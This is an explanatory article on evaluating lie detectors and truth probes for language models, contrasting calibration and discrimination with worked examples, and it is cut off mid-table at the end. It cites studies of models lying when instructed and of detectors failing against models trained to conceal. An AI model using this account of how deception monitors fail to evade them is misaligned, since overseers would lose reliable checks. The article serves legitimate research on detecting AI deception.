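# Separating calibration from discrimination when judging lie detectors for language models

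## Lie detectors, model answers and the claim that models know more than they say

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Chatbots run on such models, and some of what they write is false. A lie detector for a language model scores the model's statements for falsehood or deception. Many of these detectors use the numbers that the network computes while producing an answer, rather than the answer itself. A small classifier, called a probe, converts those numbers into a verdict.

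Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly found that probes classify statements as true or false more accurately than the models' own answers do. Some concluded that the models know more than they say, others that the models lie. Higher accuracy alone doesn't establish either conclusion. The probe may be better at telling true statements from false ones, or it may be no better at that but use a better cutoff for calling a statement true.

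### How a model answers YES or NO

A model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, the logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for what comes next. To get the model's verdict on a statement, a researcher writes a prompt that contains the statement, asks whether it is true, and compares the logits for YES and NO at the point where the answer should begin. The first minus the second is the logit margin, m. If only those two words are in play,

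probability of YES = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

A margin m of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 for YES, and a margin of 2 gives about 0.88. A model that always picks the likelier word answers YES whenever m is above zero.

This kind of verdict is read from the model's output. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) calls this querying and opens with the example of whether Sting is a police officer. The model gave "yes" a high probability, but a probe on its internal activations favoured "no".

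A model's output can be measured in more than one way. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) had a model propose an answer to a question, asked it whether that answer was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "True". *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) also looked at the probability of the bare statement, which is a weak guide to truth. OPT-6.7B made "The Earth is flat" almost 18,000 times as probable as "The world is round and rotates". Short sentences and common words raise a sentence's probability whether or not it is true. "The model's answer" therefore always depends on the prompt and the scoring method, and a poor choice of either can make the model look more ignorant than it is.

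### Activations and probes

The network turns a prompt into logits by passing it through layers, often several dozen of them. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers. According to *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in, and the network decodes the last vector into next-token probabilities. The vectors along the way are the activations, one for each layer and each token. Llama-2-7B, the other model that Azaria and Mitchell studied, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token statement produces 320 vectors.

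*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces probing to neuroscience, where researchers train pattern classifiers on brain scans to decode what a brain is representing at a given moment. Researchers can read every activation in a language model exactly, so they don't need a scanner.

To build a linear probe, a researcher collects statements, labels each one true or false, feeds them to the model one at a time, and saves the activation vector at a chosen layer, usually for the last token. The probe is a list of weights, one for each number in the vector. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability that the statement is true. Fitting the probe means adjusting the weights until these probabilities are as close as possible to the labels. The language model itself does not change. The researcher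 then judges the probe by how well it does on statements not used in the fitting.

Li and colleagues paired the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, with true and false answers to get 5,918 labelled items. They fitted a separate probe to each attention head (a component within a layer) of the model LLaMA-7B, using four fifths of the items, and tested it on the rest. Many of the probes performed at about chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. Accuracy can be higher on plainer material. A probe that Bürger and colleagues built in 2024 from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B classified 94% of unambiguous statements correctly.

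A classifier with thousands of weights might pick up on wording rather than truth. To guard against this, Azaria and Mitchell wrote 6,084 statements on six topics, then trained a small neural network, not a linear probe, on five topics and tested it on the sixth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests for the problem more directly, using a set of probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. A decoder trained only on the words of statements about cities and their negations scored 0.50, no better than guessing, on negated statements about Spanish-English translation. On the same test, the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 for two sizes of Llama-2. They did much worse on another transfer. After training on "larger than" statements, the smaller model's probe got only 7% of "smaller than" statements right, so its judgments were nearly the reverse of the truth.

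### What the term "lie detector" covers

A truth probe flags false statements, which can be honest mistakes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adopts the definition that a model lies when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false. Lie detectors therefore learn from different labels than truth probes do. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), each training example is a transcript of a user's query and the model's reply. The label is "lie" only if the model was instructed to deceive and answered wrongly on a statement that it otherwise gets right.

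Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute in Britain compared four lie detectors. The first is a deception probe based on a 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It is trained on the activations of a model instructed either to be honest or to deceive, and it scores a reply by averaging over the reply's tokens. The second follows *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), by Pacchiardi and colleagues, and doesn't use activations. After the suspect reply, the researcher asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a classifier looks for a pattern in the 50 differences between the log-probabilities of yes and no. In the third, the team's own Did-You-Lie method, the researcher asks the model whether it lied and trains a probe on the activation at the model's yes or no. The fourth uses a second language model as a judge. It reads the whole transcript, including the first model's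 written reasoning before its answer, and rates its confidence that the first model lied from 0 to 10.

Across 31 models, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models when the lies came from a prompt. When the researchers trained models to conceal something, the median balanced accuracies of the three detectors that do not read the reasoning fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on lies and honest replies, so 0.5 is chance. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) have since trained larger probes on far more data to find "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They report in *Telling FIBS* that these probes work well in the setting where the earlier ones failed.

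### How the claim arose

The claim grew out of a worry about training. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a model trained to imitate people will reproduce their misconceptions, and that a model trained to get high ratings from people may write falsehoods the raters cannot catch. If truth is useful for prediction, though, the network may still represent it internally. They called this latent knowledge and looked for it without using any labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, pairs each yes-or-no question with "Yes" and then with "No", and searches for a direction in the model's activations along which the two versions get probabilities that add up to one, with one high and the other low.

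Over five models and ten datasets, the search averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 62.8% for the models' own answers. The team also shifted the cut-off for the models' answers until half came out "Yes" and half "No", instead of accepting "Yes" whenever its logit was higher. This raised the answers' accuracy to 67.2%, eliminating slightly more than half of the search's lead.

Better evidence for latent knowledge came from a prompt full of wrong answers. The prompt lowered UnifiedQA's corrected accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models were robust to the prompt, so this evidence comes from one model. The search also may not find knowledge at all. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the same consistency conditions, and reports experiments in which unsupervised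 methods find a prominent feature other than knowledge.

Azaria and Mitchell framed the question as one about lying, at least in their title. Their classifier averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7B and 83% on Llama-2-7B. Their attempts to get a verdict from the model's output, all on OPT-6.7B, averaged at most 56%, so the fair comparison is 71% against 56%. That gap is large, and a badly placed cut-off does not obviously explain it. Azaria and Mitchell had noticed that the model leaned towards "true", so in the prompts with worked examples they compared each answer with the average answer, and accuracy stayed around 54%.

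In the same year, Li and colleagues wrote that models sometimes "know" more than they "say" (the quotation marks are theirs). They reported a 40% gap on TruthfulQA between the accuracy of their probes and the accuracy of LLaMA-7B's answers. But the probes judged existing answers while the model had to write its own, so the gap compares accuracy on two different tasks.

By the end of 2023, two readings were in circulation. One was that models lie. Liu and colleagues traced this reading to several earlier papers, including Azaria and Mitchell's, but credited much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. The other reading, which caught on, was that models have latent knowledge that fails to reach the output, with no suggestion of intent. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) put it in their title, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) extended it to economic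 statistics, where a linear model on the activations, fitted to a few dozen labelled examples, often beat the language model's written estimates. *Split Personality Training* (2026) treats it as established and connects it with the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it represents internally. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe such claims as now common.

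### From a higher score to a lie

Stephen Casper, in a talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, described how fast the reasoning can run. Suppose a model gets 70% of a dataset right and a probe on its activations gets 75%. One might infer that on the remaining five percent or so the model has the truth somewhere inside it and says something false anyway. Casper raised the inference in order to reject it. Spelled out, it has four steps:

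1. The probe classifies more statements correctly than the model's output does.
2. So the probe's scores separate true statements from false ones better than the output's scores do.
3. So the model's internal state holds usable information about truth that the output does not express.
4. So the model knows the truth and withholds it.

Accuracy figures establish step 1, but step 2 can still fail. Suppose a model is tested on 50 true and 50 false statements. It gives every true statement a probability of YES between 0.90 and 0.99, and every false one a probability between 0.70 and 0.89. It ranks every true statement above every false one, but because all the probabilities are above 0.5, it answers YES every time and scores 50%. A probe that gets 40 of the true statements and 40 of the false ones right scores 80%. It beats the model by 30 points even though it is worse at telling true from false,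 since it ranks ten false statements above ten true ones. Similarly, a small model that Villuri and colleagues tested answered YES to all 1,200 items, although its logit margins ranked them well.

Forecasters call these two qualities calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. She discriminates well if she gives higher chances to days that turn out wet than to days that stay dry. The all-YES model discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. Real models can also improve in one without improving much in the other. When Kadavath and colleagues put more worked examples into the prompt, the models' probabilities for their own answers became better calibrated, with less effect on how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

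Step 2 may still be true in a given case, and some studies test it directly by comparing rankings. Orgad and colleagues measured how well each score separates a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones across all possible cut-offs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, a probe on the tokens of the answer itself reached 0.85, and the best score from the output probabilities reached 0.75. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct the figures were closer, at 0.83 and 0.79. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some score from its internal computations ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more often than any score from its output probabilities does. The average relative gap across three models was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

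Results like these move the argument to step 3. A supervised probe has usually seen hundreds or thousands of labelled examples of the task, while the model answers after seeing a handful or none, so part of the probe's advantage may come from that training. The comparison also depends on what counts as the model's output. If the logit margin already ranks the statements well, the information is available to anyone who reads the margin instead of the model's worded answer.

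Step 4 requires both a belief and an act of withholding, and a probe's success at predicting which statements are true does not by itself establish either. Azaria and Mitchell describe how a model can produce a falsehood without withholding anything. A model writes one token at a time and cannot take a token back. In one of their examples, a sentence places Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco, in "the republic of Niger". Many African countries are republics, so "the republic of" is a likely continuation of "a town in Africa located in". But Morocco is a kingdom, so once the model has written those words, the correct name no longer fits. The activations may well mark the finished sentence as false even if the model never had the truth ready and held it back.

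## Calibration: whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies

The all-YES model in the earlier example ranked its statements perfectly but was badly calibrated. The definition of calibration applies to any reader, meaning any procedure that gives a statement a probability of being true, whether it uses the model's answer or a probe. A reader is calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives probability p, a share p are true, for every p that it uses. With S for the reader's probability and Y for the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false),

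P(Y = 1 | S = p) = p.

Calibration can only be checked over many cases. If a detector gives a statement a 0.8 probability of being true and it turns out false, it may be one of the 20 in 100 such statements that should be false. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an early example of the check from weather forecasting, a 1920 table that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain fell in 7 of the 31 cases (23%) where the forecast was 20–29%, which is about as often as predicted. It fell in 8 of the 15 cases (53%) where the forecast was 40–49%, which is slightly more often than predicted.

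### From a table to a reliability diagram

Suppose a reader sorts 100 statements into five groups of 20, and a researcher then counts the true ones in each group.

| Stated probability | Statements | True | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

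A reliability diagram plots this table. Stated probability is on the horizontal axis and observed frequency is on the vertical axis, so the top row becomes a dot at (0.1, 0.25) and the bottom row a dot at (0.9, 0.75). A calibrated reader's dots lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), apart from chance variation. Here the dots lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, which means the reader is overconfident and its probabilities are too close to 0 and 1.

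The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the statements:

ECE = 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.10.

In practice, detectors rarely repeat the same probability, so researchers usually divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and compare the average stated probability in each bin with the observed frequency. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) does this with ten bins for 3,020 forecasts by a language model. The model's written confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093 and was too high when it was above 0.5. The probabilities from a probe on the model's activations stayed close to the observed frequencies, with an ECE of 0.044, but the probe was no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones.

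### Slope errors and offset errors

The overconfident reader in the table makes a slope error, meaning that its probabilities are too extreme on both sides of 0.5. A slope error can also run the other way, with probabilities too close to 0.5 on both sides. The error is easiest to see on the logit scale, where the logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). For a model's YES or NO, this is the logit margin m. Halving every logit in the table's left-hand column gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75, which match the observed frequencies.

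Another reader might sort the same statements into the same five groups but give them probabilities of 0.57, 0.73, 0.80, 0.86 and 0.92. Every logit is too high by about 1.39, so the odds are four times what they should be. This is an offset error, and the reader's ECE is 0.28.

With a cut-off at 0.5, the overconfident reader gets 64 of the 100 statements right, whichever way it answers in the middle group. Correcting its slope doesn't change this, because halving a logit doesn't change its sign. The shifted reader calls everything true and gets 50 right, but subtracting 1.39 from its logits raises that to 64. Of the two errors, only an offset can therefore explain why a probe beats a model's answers on accuracy.

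To measure both errors at once, statisticians fit the equation

logit of the true frequency = α + β × logit of the stated probability.

A calibrated reader has α = 0 and β = 1. The overconfident reader has β = 0.5, and the shifted one has α = −1.39. A reader can have both faults. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for coronary artery disease that was developed on 5,677 patients and that doctors in Innsbruck tested on 4,888 others. Its intercept α was −1.04 and its slope β was 0.63, so its risk estimates were too high overall and too extreme. The paper also compares two calculators of heart risk that rank patients almost equally well. At the usual 20% cut-off, the well-calibrated one selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other, which overestimates risk, selects 206.

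### "This statement is true" and "my answer is correct"

So far p has been the probability that a statement is true. Much of the machine-learning literature instead measures calibration using the classifier's confidence in the answer it picks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier as calibrated if a share c of the answers it gives with confidence c are correct. For a yes-or-no question, c is the larger of p and 1 − p.

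Calibration of the chosen answer can hide an offset in the probability of truth. Suppose a reader gives 0.8 to 50 statements, of which 35 are true, and 0.2 to another 50, of which 5 are true. Its probability of truth is 0.10 too high in both groups, so its ECE for truth is 0.10. But it answers "true" for the first group and "false" for the second, always with a confidence of 0.8, and it is right 35 + 45 = 80 times in 100, so its ECE for the chosen answer is zero. Its bias towards "true" makes it overconfident when it answers "true" and underconfident when it answers "false", and the two errors cancel.

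A finding that a language model is "well calibrated" therefore needs checking before anyone uses it to argue that the model's YES/NO cut-off is in the right place. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) distinguishes two more targets, the next token and the answer to a question. According to the paper, language models are generally fairly well calibrated on both after pretraining, but reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can worsen this calibration.

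### What the bins do to the ECE

The ECE depends heavily on the bins. If all 100 statements from the table go into one bin, the average stated probability and the observed frequency are both 0.5, so the ECE falls from 0.10 to zero. Using too many bins inflates the ECE. A bin with a dozen statements will seldom contain exactly the expected share of true ones, even if the reader is perfectly calibrated. Because the ECE adds up absolute gaps, these chance gaps accumulate instead of cancelling.

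Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times, with 200 cases and 15 bins of equal width. The ECE was consistently well above zero, so an ECE of 0.05 on 200 statements may be only noise. They found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers and that bins holding equal numbers of cases reduce it. The bias can also affect which recalibration method is chosen. Choosing among three methods by the usual ECE found the best one for only three of ten image classifiers, while their less biased version found it for seven. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can estimate the squared version of the error consistently from finite data without making some assumption.

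The reliability diagram also depends on the choice of bins. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and got three drastically different diagrams. They instead determine the bins from the data, assuming only that a higher score never means a lower chance of the event. They do this with isotonic regression, which uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to find the non-decreasing function of the score with the smallest mean squared error.

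Take six statements with scores of 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, of which the ones at 0.30, 0.75 and 0.90 are true.

1. Start with the outcomes themselves as estimates: 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.
2. Go from left to right until an estimate falls. It falls from 1 to 0 between the scores 0.30 and 0.45. Pool those two statements and give both their average: 0, ½, ½, 0, 1, 1.
3. The estimates now fall from ½ to 0 at the score 0.60. Pool that statement with the pair before it: 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1.
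4. Nothing falls any more, so stop.

The new diagram plots these estimates against the original scores. Each flat stretch is a bin, and its height is the observed frequency inside it. In the example, the scores from 0.30 to 0.60 form one bin with a frequency of one third. Researchers don't choose the number of bins, so two researchers with the same data will draw the same diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues add a band around the diagonal that shows how far a calibrated reader's curve would deviate by chance at that sample size. With six statements, the band would cover most of the plot, and the estimates of 0 and 1 at the ends would be unreliable.

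### Recalibration

A researcher who knows how a detector is miscalibrated can correct its probabilities without changing the detector. Recalibration fits a function that turns the detector's original scores into new probabilities, using cases kept out of both training and testing. The four methods below differ mainly in how flexible that function is. Here z is the original logit and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

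| Method | New probability | What it can repair | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fitted bias | σ(z + b) | Offset | The share of true statements |
| Temperature scaling | σ(z / T), with T above 0 | Slope | A modest labelled set |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | Slope and offset | A modest labelled set with both true and false statements |
| Isotonic regression | A never-falling step function of z | Any distortion that keeps the order | Hundreds of labelled statements |

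To fit the single bias b, a researcher needs to know only the share of statements that are true, not which ones. This is because the best-fitting b makes the average new probability equal to that share. Burns and colleagues relied on much the same fact when they shifted the models' cut-off until half the answers came out "Yes".

Temperature scaling is the most popular calibration method for neural networks, but it can't correct an offset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as Platt scaling with b fixed at zero. Dividing a logit by a positive number cannot change its sign, so every YES stays a YES. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear method has this property. Temperature scaling can therefore neither lower nor raise accuracy. If a probe still beats a model's answers after temperature scaling, the model's cut-off may be as badly placed as before. The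 method also fails if the reader gets every calibration case right, which is likely when the calibration set is small. The best fit then pushes all probabilities to 0 or 1.

Platt scaling takes logits as input, but users sometimes give it probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues show that it then does little to correct an overconfident classifier and can miscalibrate one that was already calibrated.

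Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it needs enough labels to learn the shape. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 positive and 200 negative cases for estimating a full calibration curve, and consider it defensible to estimate only α and β when there are fewer. In a medical study, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained truth probes on answers to exam questions and fitted both Platt scaling and isotonic regression on about 100 statements. Platt scaling should be safer with so few labels because it fits only two numbers. They measured the ECE on only about 100 further statements, using ten bins, so the estimate may be quite noisy.

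With enough data, isotonic regression can calibrate confidence scores very well. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's stated confidence on trivia questions, which lowers the ECE from 0.322 to 0.038. A linear probe on the same task has an ECE of 0.031, so the regression removes nearly all of the probe's advantage in calibration.

None of these methods adds information about which statements are true. Isotonic regression, for instance, can't correct a reader that tends to score false statements above true ones, such as the Llama-2 probe that got only 7% of "smaller than" statements right. It would pool nearly all the statements into one bin and give them the same probability. Platt scaling could reverse the scores with a negative a, but it would then no longer preserve the reader's order.

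### A perfectly calibrated reader that knows nothing

A reader can fully satisfy the formal definition of calibration and still be useless for telling true statements from false ones. For example, suppose a reader ignores the statement and always outputs the base rate, the overall share of true statements. On the 100 statements in the table, it outputs 0.5 every time. Fifty of them are true, so its diagram is a single dot on the diagonal and its ECE is zero.

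The overconfident reader is more useful despite its ECE of 0.10, because three quarters of the statements it puts at 0.9 are true, compared with only a quarter of those it puts at 0.1. A low ECE is therefore no evidence that a reader can tell true statements from false ones. Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting ECE with a score such as the mean squared error of the probabilities, which also reflects this ability.

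### Why a fitted probe starts with its cut-off in place

A probe fitted by logistic regression gets much of its calibration from the fitting. Let xᵢ be the activation vector of statement i, yᵢ its label, and pᵢ = σ(w·xᵢ + b) the probe's probability. The fitting procedure minimises the log loss, the sum of −ln(pᵢ) over true statements and −ln(1 − pᵢ) over false ones. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each parameter is zero, which gives

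Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0 and Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ = 0.

The left-hand equation makes the average probability equal the share of true statements, so the probe has no overall offset on its training statements. Together, the equations also make the probe's errors uncorrelated with its own logit. Platt scaling would impose the same conditions on the same data, so it would return a = 1 and b = 0, which means the probe has no slope error on those statements either.

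New statements from the same source are a harder test. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that ordinary logistic regression is overconfident even when its assumptions hold exactly and data are plentiful. The error is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of examples. Probes often have much less data, with thousands of activations per statement and only hundreds of statements. A linear probe can then usually separate its training set perfectly, so without a penalty on large weights, its weights grow without limit and its probabilities move to nearly 0 or 1. Researchers generally get better calibration by adding such a penalty, but the penalty that is best for accuracy may not be best for calibration. Mishra and colleagues used one, with 800 training statements, and their probes were still badly miscalibrated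 before any correction. The probes in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), however, have an ECE of 0.010 or less without correction.

The overconfidence that Bai and colleagues describe is a slope error, which does not move the cut-off. The penalty normally leaves the constant b alone, so the equation that rules out an offset on the training data still holds. A probe may thus give probabilities that are far too extreme and still have its cut-off about where it should be for statements like those it was trained on, because the cut-off was fitted to labels. But nothing in a language model's training sets the logit margin behind its own YES or NO to zero at the point where a statement from this particular dataset, in this particular prompt, is as likely to be true as false.

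## Discrimination: whether true and false statements receive different scores

A lie detector that always outputs the base rate is calibrated, but it can't discriminate between true and false statements because it gives them all the same score. A detector discriminates if true statements tend to get different scores from false ones, normally higher ones. Discrimination doesn't depend on the sizes of the scores or the position of the cut-off. Researchers usually measure it with the ROC curve and the area under that curve.

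### The ROC curve and its area

A reader can turn scores into verdicts by choosing a cut-off and calling every statement that scores above it true. The true positive rate is the share of true statements above the cut-off, and the false positive rate is the share of false statements above it. Lowering the cut-off never reduces either rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. It runs from (0, 0), where the reader calls nothing true, to (1, 1), where the reader calls everything true. For a lie detector, the positive cases are lies instead, so a false positive is an honest reply that the detector flags.

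The six statements used earlier to explain isotonic regression have scores from 0.15 to 0.90, and the ones at 0.30, 0.75 and 0.90 are true. Lowering the cut-off past one score at a time gives the curve.

| Score passed | Statement | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | true | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | true | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.60 | false | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.45 | false | 2/3 | 2/3 |
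| 0.30 | true | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.15 | false | 1 | 1 |

The curve goes up at each true statement and to the right at each false one. Each step to the right is 1/3 wide, and the heights at those steps are 2/3, 2/3 and 1, so the area under the curve (the AUROC) is 1/3 × (2/3 + 2/3 + 1) = 7/9, or about 0.78.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Pairing each of the three true statements with each of the three false ones makes nine pairs. The true statements at 0.90 and 0.75 outscore all three false ones, and the one at 0.30 outscores only the one at 0.15, so the true statement has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs. The two methods agree because each step to the right on the ROC curve corresponds to one false statement, and the curve's height there is the share of true statements that outscore it. The AUROC is therefore the probability that a random true statement outscores a random false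 one, with a tie counting as half. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives the proof for continuous scores. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

Ties matter when a researcher uses the model's worded answers as scores, because these take only two values. For the all-YES model described earlier, every pair of worded answers is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, even though its logit margins have an AUROC of 1. Comparing a probe's scores with a model's words therefore discards the ranking given by the model's margins. That ranking can be good. In tests by Villuri and colleagues, the margin alone scored between 0.887 and 0.980.

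### Why recalibration leaves the AUROC alone

Replacing every score S with h(S), where h is strictly increasing, does not change the ROC curve. The new score h(S) is above a cut-off r exactly when S is above h⁻¹(r), so every cut-off on the new scores selects the same statements as some cut-off on the old ones. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) gives this proof. The result applies to adding a constant to the logits, temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive slope.

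The overconfident reader and the shifted reader from the discussion of calibration differ in ECE and in accuracy, but both have an AUROC of 0.69 because they sort the statements into the same five groups in the same order. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes AUROC as a measure of potential predictive ability. A reader may need recalibration to realise that potential.

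Isotonic regression is a partial exception because it can make two scores equal, though it never reverses their order. In the six-statement example, it pools the scores 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60. The true statement at 0.30 had scored below the two false ones and now ties with them, so the AUROC rises from 7/9 to 8/9. This pooling was fitted to the labels of those same statements, which is how it tied scores that were in the wrong order. On new statements, it might tie scores that were in the right order, which would lower the AUROC. It is safer to compute the AUROC from the original scores.

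Comparing AUROCs tests the second step in the argument from accuracy to lying, the claim that the probe separates true from false statements better than the output does. If a probe has a higher AUROC than the logit margin on the same statements, by more than chance would produce, a badly placed cut-off cannot explain the difference.

### Resolution

Forecasters also measure discrimination by asking how much the observed frequency changes with the score. Put the n statements into groups by score, with n_k statements in group k, of which a share f_k are true. If the overall share of true statements is ȳ, then

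resolution = Σ (n_k / n) (f_k − ȳ)².

Resolution is the variance of the observed frequencies around the base rate, ȳ. The five groups of 20 statements had frequencies of 0.25, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75, so their resolution is 0.2 × (0.25² + 0.10² + 0² + 0.10² + 0.25²) = 0.029. The maximum is ȳ(1 − ȳ), here 0.25, which a reader reaches if each group is entirely true or entirely false. The formula uses the scores only to form the groups, so the overconfident reader and the shifted reader also have a resolution of 0.029.

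Resolution depends on the base rate, while AUROC does not. A reader with only two scores might give the high score to 80% of true statements and 20% of false ones. Its AUROC is 0.80 on any mixture. If half the statements are true, the observed frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2, and the resolution is 0.09. If only 10% are true, the high score goes to 8 true and 18 false statements in every 100. The frequencies are 0.31 and 0.03, and the resolution drops to 0.015. The reader separates true from false statements equally well in both mixtures, but the second has less variation in truth value to explain.

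AUROC is therefore convenient for comparing detectors on models that make errors at different rates. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, chose it partly for this reason. They trained linear probes to catch mistakes in tool calls, the structured commands a language model uses to operate other software. For most models, the probes had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the words of a call were according to the model, had an average AUROC of 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for models with 70 billion. But perplexity is only one measure based on the output, and an indirect one, because it also reflects how unusual the wording is.

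### A reader that ranks backwards

Suppose a reader gives 0.1 to 50 true statements and 0.9 to 50 false ones. Its AUROC is 0, the worst possible value, but its resolution is 0.25, the best possible, because the resolution formula squares each distance from the base rate and so ignores its direction. Isotonic regression cannot reverse the order of the scores, so it gives all 100 statements a score of 0.5, which removes all discrimination.

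Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, measure discrimination after isotonic regression. With squared error as the scoring rule, their measure is the variance of the isotonic estimates instead of the raw frequencies. It equals resolution whenever the observed frequency never falls as the detector's score rises, and is zero for the backwards reader. They argue that a falling stretch in a reliability diagram is counterintuitive and that practitioners routinely dismiss it as an artefact.

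Isotonic regression also solves a problem with small groups. If no two statements share a score, each forms its own group, in which the frequency of true statements is 0 or 1, so even random scores reach the maximum resolution. For the six statements, resolution is 0.25 before isotonic regression and 0.14 after it.

Whether the backwards reader discriminates depends on what the researcher wants to know. As it stands, it would pick out exactly the wrong statements, but its scores still separate true statements from false ones, and a few labelled examples would be enough to show that they need reversing. The Llama-2 probe that got only 7% of "smaller than" statements right is close to this case. An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore indicates that the scores carry information with the wrong sign. The labels used to choose the direction should come from outside the test set, because a researcher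 who picks the better direction on the test set can never report an AUROC below 0.5, even for a reader that guesses.

### Equal areas, different curves

Two readers can have the same AUROC and still be good at different things. Imagine two lie detectors:

- Detector A gives half of the lies higher scores than any honest reply, and can't tell the other lies from honest replies.
- Detector B gives half of the honest replies lower scores than any lie, and can't tell the other honest replies from lies.

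A and B both have an AUROC of 0.75. With false alarms on 1% of honest replies, A catches 50.5% of the lies and B catches 2%. With false alarms on half of the honest replies, A catches 75% of the lies and B catches all of them. A is therefore better for flagging lies when false alarms must be rare, and B is better for clearing replies that need no further check. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* counts one scorer as more accurate than another only if its ROC curve is at least as high at every false positive rate, so neither scorer is more accurate when the curves cross.

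Equal areas also do not guarantee equal accuracy, even with ideal cut-offs. If 10% of replies are lies, A can flag half of the lies without flagging any true replies, which makes it right on 95% of replies. B's best accuracy is 90%, which it gets by flagging nothing. Resolution reflects this difference, at 0.043 for A and 0.008 for B. So if a probe is more accurate than a model's output but has the same AUROC, the model's cut-off is an obvious possible cause, but the researcher still has to check the ROC curves.

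### Pooled data

The AUROC and resolution don't show what a reader used to separate the statements. Suppose a test set has 100 statements on each of two topics, with 90 true on the first topic and 10 true on the second. A reader that recognises only the topic gives 0.9 to every statement on the first and 0.1 to every statement on the second.

There are 100 true and 100 false statements, which make 10,000 pairs:

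| True statement from | False statement from | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
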